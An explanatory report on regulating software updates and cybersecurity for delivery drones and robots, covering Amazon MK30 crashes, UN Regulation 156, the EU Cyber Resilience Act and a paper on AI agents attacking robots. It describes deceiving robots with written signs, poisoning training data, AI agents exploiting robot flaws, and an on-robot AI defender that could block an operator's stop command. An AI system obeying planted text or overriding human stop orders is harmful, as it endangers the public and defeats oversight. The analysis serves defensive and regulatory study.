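On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which republishes a Bloomberg report, says that each drone cut power to its six propellers, one at 217 feet (66 metres) and the other at 183 feet (56 metres). Nobody was hurt.

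According to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record, the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that faulty lidar readings made the software conclude that the drones had landed.

Rain's role is less certain. Bloomberg and DroneDJ (2025) reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The final report deserves more weight than earlier documents, so the safest conclusion is that the update caused a wrong height reading and that rain may not have been involved.

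An earlier design change may also have mattered. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that closed when they touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a faulty lidar alone would not have made it register one. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company said it was irresponsible to assume that the switches would have prevented the crashes, and that it had found other ways to do what the switches did. The probable cause finding does not mention the switches.

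If Bloomberg's account is right, removing the switches may have looked acceptable while the lidar software worked, and changing the lidar software may have looked acceptable to anyone who thought the switches were still there. An impact assessment should therefore cover everything that depends on the changed part in the device as it is now. A simple run-time monitor could also have helped, for example by blocking any command to stop the propellers while an air-pressure sensor showed a height of 60 metres.

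The tests found the fault on a closed range. Amazon paused its customer deliveries on 17 January 2025 and, according to Chain Store Age (2025), said it would resume them once the FAA had approved its software changes. Amazon denied that the crashes were the main reason for the pause and later explained that dust could disturb the height readings. The FAA approved the changes, including those to the altitude sensing, on 12 March, nearly eight weeks after the pause began and before deliveries resumed. That wait is reasonable for a change to flight software, but it would be long if attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

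### Whether a retrained model reopens approval

Regulation 156 does not single out learned components, so a retrained network faces the same questions as any other update. On a strict reading, retraining always invalidates the old test results because the manufacturer tested different weights. A manufacturer could reply that the results still stand if the new network passes the same tests, and an authority could reasonably accept this after seeing the new results. But checking whether old results still hold covers only tests that someone ran. If the original approval included no tests with doctored stop signs, there is no result to invalidate, so the check would not detect that a van had become easier to fool with them.

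The rules for updating vehicles already on the road are also unsettled. Zastrow (2021), a set of slides from the carmaker Stellantis, lists the legal basis for sending registered vehicles updates that affect their approval as an open point. Negotiators are still working on it. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers seek separate approvals for the software of new and registered vehicles. Another paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, proposes dropping a duty to declare every change of software version, because manufacturers would already declare versions under each regulation. Such declarations are the easiest way for an authority to notice if a manufacturer retrains its network every month.

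Regulation 156 originally covered cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles, according to a copy of the text on Glama. It did not cover category L, where France has put its road-going delivery robots. Those robots therefore need security approval under Regulation 155 but no audit of their updates, unless amendments or French rules require one.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, an update that amounts to a "substantial modification" makes the robot a new product, which needs a fresh conformity assessment, although the maker need not repeat tests on unaffected parts. According to the law firm Orrick in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), whether an update meets this test depends on whether it changes the intended purpose, significantly alters the security risk or affects compliance with the requirements. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's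 guidance of July 2026, even a security update can be a substantial modification, for example if it opens a new external interface or materially changes the flow of data.

A retrained pedestrian detector has the same purpose, interfaces and data flows as before, so its maker would normally conclude that nothing substantial has changed. Adding a vision-language model that reads street signs should count as a substantial change, because anyone could then influence the robot with words on a sheet of paper, which the original risk assessment probably did not foresee. Training data from a new, unchecked supplier is harder to judge, because the robot works as before but someone new could have poisoned the model.

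Whether a software or model change reopens the assessment matters less for a delivery robot than for a van. The robot's maker may assess its own product, so it would check its own work again, whereas reassessing the van involves an outside authority.

### Fixing and reporting flaws after sale

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to handle vulnerabilities and test the product regularly for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Under the Commission's guidance, makers must also review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than only repeating the same ones. Makers of tracking drones should therefore test them against the published attack that uses a patterned umbrella to draw drones towards it.

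Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw must notify both the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines run from when the maker becomes aware of the exploitation, whereas the proposed American drone rule counts from the incident.

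After the support period, a manufacturer must still report exploited vulnerabilities but no longer has to fix them. It could have to report that thieves are steering its seven-year-old robots, yet have no obligation under the Act to stop them. A delivery company would be wise to retire its robots when support ends. Regulation 155 is stricter because it requires the manufacturer to continue its security processes until the last vehicle of the model is off the road.

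It is unclear how the reporting duty applies to deception. If a gang uses written signs to divert robots into an alley and rob them, the maker has to decide whether obeying the signs is a vulnerability. If it is, the 24-hour deadline applies. But the maker could treat the thefts as ordinary crime and report nothing, leaving the authorities to learn about them only from the police or the press.

| Case | Regulation 156, for the van | Cyber Resilience Act, for the pavement robot |
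|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | Protects the update process; Regulation 155 covers the search for new flaws | Requires a fix without delay, and a report if attackers use the flaw |
| False position | A changed position check may affect the approval | Requires a fix if the maker accepts the weakness as a vulnerability |
| Misleading sign | Retraining may invalidate old results, if anyone ran such tests | Same condition; a retrained detector rarely counts as a substantial modification |
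| Altered model | Protects updates and version numbers from tampering, but not training data | Requires secure updates; leaves poisoned data to the risk assessment |

The Commission's guidance on the Act treats software build systems and the servers that distribute security updates as the maker's internal systems, outside the product. An intruder in those systems could send an altered model to the whole fleet. The Act still requires the maker to distribute updates securely, but an assessor who examines only the product may never look at the servers.

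### The argument that AI agents outpace certificates

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that a maker can fully comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and still end up with a worthless certificate. The paper attributes this to the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help and now search for and exploit flaws in other people's products. Mayoral-Vilches's firm, Alias Robotics, makes the tools that attack and defend the robots in the paper's tests.

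According to Mayoral-Vilches, the Act relies on four assumptions: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, the flaws known on the day of sale are a fair guide to those attackers can find soon afterwards, attacks are rare enough to notice one by one, and makers can fix flaws before attackers use them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Act could still work without the first assumption, because it already lets makers deal with the most serious flaws first, but not without the others. A robot with no known flaws on Monday may have one by Friday even if nobody has touched it, and each attempt costs the attacker about $100.

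The evidence for cheaper attacks is strong. In an August 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 real, previously unknown ones in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task. Agents have improved since. An older, much-quoted result is weaker evidence because the agent had a published description of each of the 15 known flaws it was tested on. It exploited 87% of them with the descriptions but only 7% without.

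*Certifying Ghosts* also cites 3,549 flaws with known exploits. Their median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Part of this fall may come from how the flaws are counted. If they are grouped by year of disclosure, those from 2018 have had seven years to acquire a late exploit and those from 2025 only months, which lowers the recent medians. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that much of the fall came before agents were capable. Even so, quarterly fixes are too slow for flaws that attackers exploit within a day.

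The robot evidence is less convincing as an argument about certificates. On Unitree's G1 humanoid, the attacking agent gained remote control by exploiting a flaw in the Bluetooth setup, which was possible because the whole fleet shared secret keys. On a Hookii robotic lawnmower, it used 38 flaws that AI had found to override the safety functions and the virtual fence. The mower's entry points included a debugging service that required no login, and more than 267 devices were exposed.

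These faults existed on the day of sale. A shared key and a debugging service open to anyone would breach the Act's access requirements, and a competent assessor could have found both. The two robots show that agents make bad security easy to exploit, but not that a sound certificate expires. Evidence of that would be a robot that passed a proper assessment and was then compromised by an agent without any change to its software. Mayoral-Vilches predicts such a compromise across a whole group of products. This is plausible because an agent that searches for months may find a flaw that an assessor misses in a week.

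### Testing all the time without updating all the time

The proposed remedy is "continuous conformity", in which a certificate would attest that an AI agent is constantly defending the product by attacking it, working out what an attacker could now do and passing on the fixes. To test the idea, Mayoral-Vilches attacked the same two robots again with the company's Robot Immune System installed. The attacking agent completed 14% of its objectives on the humanoid, down from 79%, and 8% on the mower, down from 75%. It no longer gained control of any safety-critical function.

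The product combines an AI defender with a firewall, tighter settings and logging. The test compared the whole package with no protection, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed. Closing the mower's debugging service would have blocked that route without any AI. The paper describes its reported response times, under 8 and 12 seconds, as illustrative. The same firm is behind the attacker, the defender and the proposal to make such defence part of the law, so an independent team should repeat the test before a regulator relies on it.

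Twenty-three contests between attacking and defending agents give better evidence that defenders can keep up. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, and the attackers gained entry in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Mayoral-Vilches interprets this as a balance between the two sides, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a real advantage for either.

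The main objection to constant defence is that safety approval depends on a device staying the same for long enough to test it. A maker that patches its flight software every night would never collect the 30,000 failure-free hours that support even a modest claim about the software's failure rate. Amazon's drones have also fallen after a software update.

The maker can avoid much of this conflict by separating testing from updating. An agent can attack a copy of the robot in a laboratory every night without changing any robot on the street. When it finds a flaw, the maker can often fix it without changing the driving software, for example by adding a permission check in the cloud service, replacing a stolen key or switching off a feature. Yarbo's and Pudu's flaws were of this kind. A flaw in the detector or the flight software is harder to fix because the change needs new safety tests. The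 maker can lower the robots' speed or restrict their routes until those tests are done.

A run-time monitor also lets the maker replace the network quickly, because the monitor stays the same. Updates to the monitor should need separate permission, so that a hurried security fix cannot alter it by accident.

An AI defender on the robot itself needs the same caution. It can block messages, so it could mistakenly block an operator's order to stop. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the defender is another target for attackers and that people must supervise it. An assessor could require that the defender be unable to delay a stop command or change the monitor.

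The paper's most useful recommendation does not depend on any vendor's product. The authorities would publish a description of what attackers can currently do, update it periodically, and have makers assess their products against it. The Act's duty to review tests is a step toward this, but for delivery robots it does not provide for an outsider to routinely read the results.

### Field data and fleet records

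Constant attack tests cover deliberate harm. The equivalent for accidents is continuous assurance, in which the maker keeps checking a safety claim against data from devices in use and strengthens or withdraws the claim accordingly.

Suppose the maker claims that its robot misses a person at a crossing at most once in 10,000 crossings, and staff review recordings of 50,000 crossings. If the claim is true, they should find about five misses at most, and the chance of finding twelve or more is about 0.5%. If they do find twelve, the maker should withdraw the claim and have operators approve each crossing until it finds the cause. If they find none, the rule of three supports a stronger claim of about one miss in 17,000 crossings. At ten seconds per recording, the review takes roughly 140 hours, which is practical for a fleet operator.

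The maker should set these thresholds and their consequences before release. A company that decides afterwards how many misses are too many will be tempted to explain each one away.

Reviewers can look at only a sample, so makers also watch for drift, a gradual change in what the device sees or how it responds. If a detector normally reports a pedestrian in 8% of images and the figure drops to 5% in one city, there may be fewer people about, or the detector may be missing more of them, and someone has to look at the images to find out. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* recommends drift monitoring and oversight of retraining, but finds that practical guidance for the years in service is still vague or left to developers and operators. Zheng and colleagues want the documented assumptions about a learned component to have version numbers and be updated along with the model, its training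 data and the evidence from use. They list certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved problem.

Two collisions in Amazon's drone fleet show the value of field data and how quickly a company has to act on them. On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), a copy of the investigators' record, Amazon's crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day. That morning they scanned at about 06:58, and the crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. The first drone hit it at 09:49. The second took off at 09:56 and hit it two minutes later.

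The loss of the first drone, seven minutes before the second left, was evidence against the claim that the route was clear. A rule that holds all departures on a route after an unexplained loss would have kept the second drone on the ground.

Investigators could reconstruct the second drone's flight almost to the second from its downloaded data. The published account gives times, heights and positions, but not what the drone's obstacle detection registered. It is therefore unclear from the account whether the drone failed to detect the crane or detected it too late, which a maker would need to know before retraining any model.

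Less information becomes public about smaller events. When an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, that November, Amazon reported it and the FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB did not investigate because the event fell below its threshold. Near misses like this are the most plentiful evidence about a fleet, but outsiders depend largely on the company to disclose them.

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a separate recorder, the Independent Conformance Monitor, for robots in industrial plants. The paper sets eleven requirements, each of which an outsider can check. The proposal is partly a response to EU law on machinery, AI and product liability, under which missing evidence about how a machine behaved has legal consequences.

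The proposal lists three limits of such a recorder. It responds too slowly to prevent an accident, so it cannot replace the run-time monitor. Its accuracy also depends on calibration, because averaging thousands of readings will not correct a speed sensor that reads 5% low. A recorder that learns what is normal while the robot is still starting up may use a wrong baseline and then record a faulty robot as normal. The paper reports no trials on real machines. Before using such a recorder, an assessor would need to make the robot break a limit on purpose and check that the violation appears in the record.
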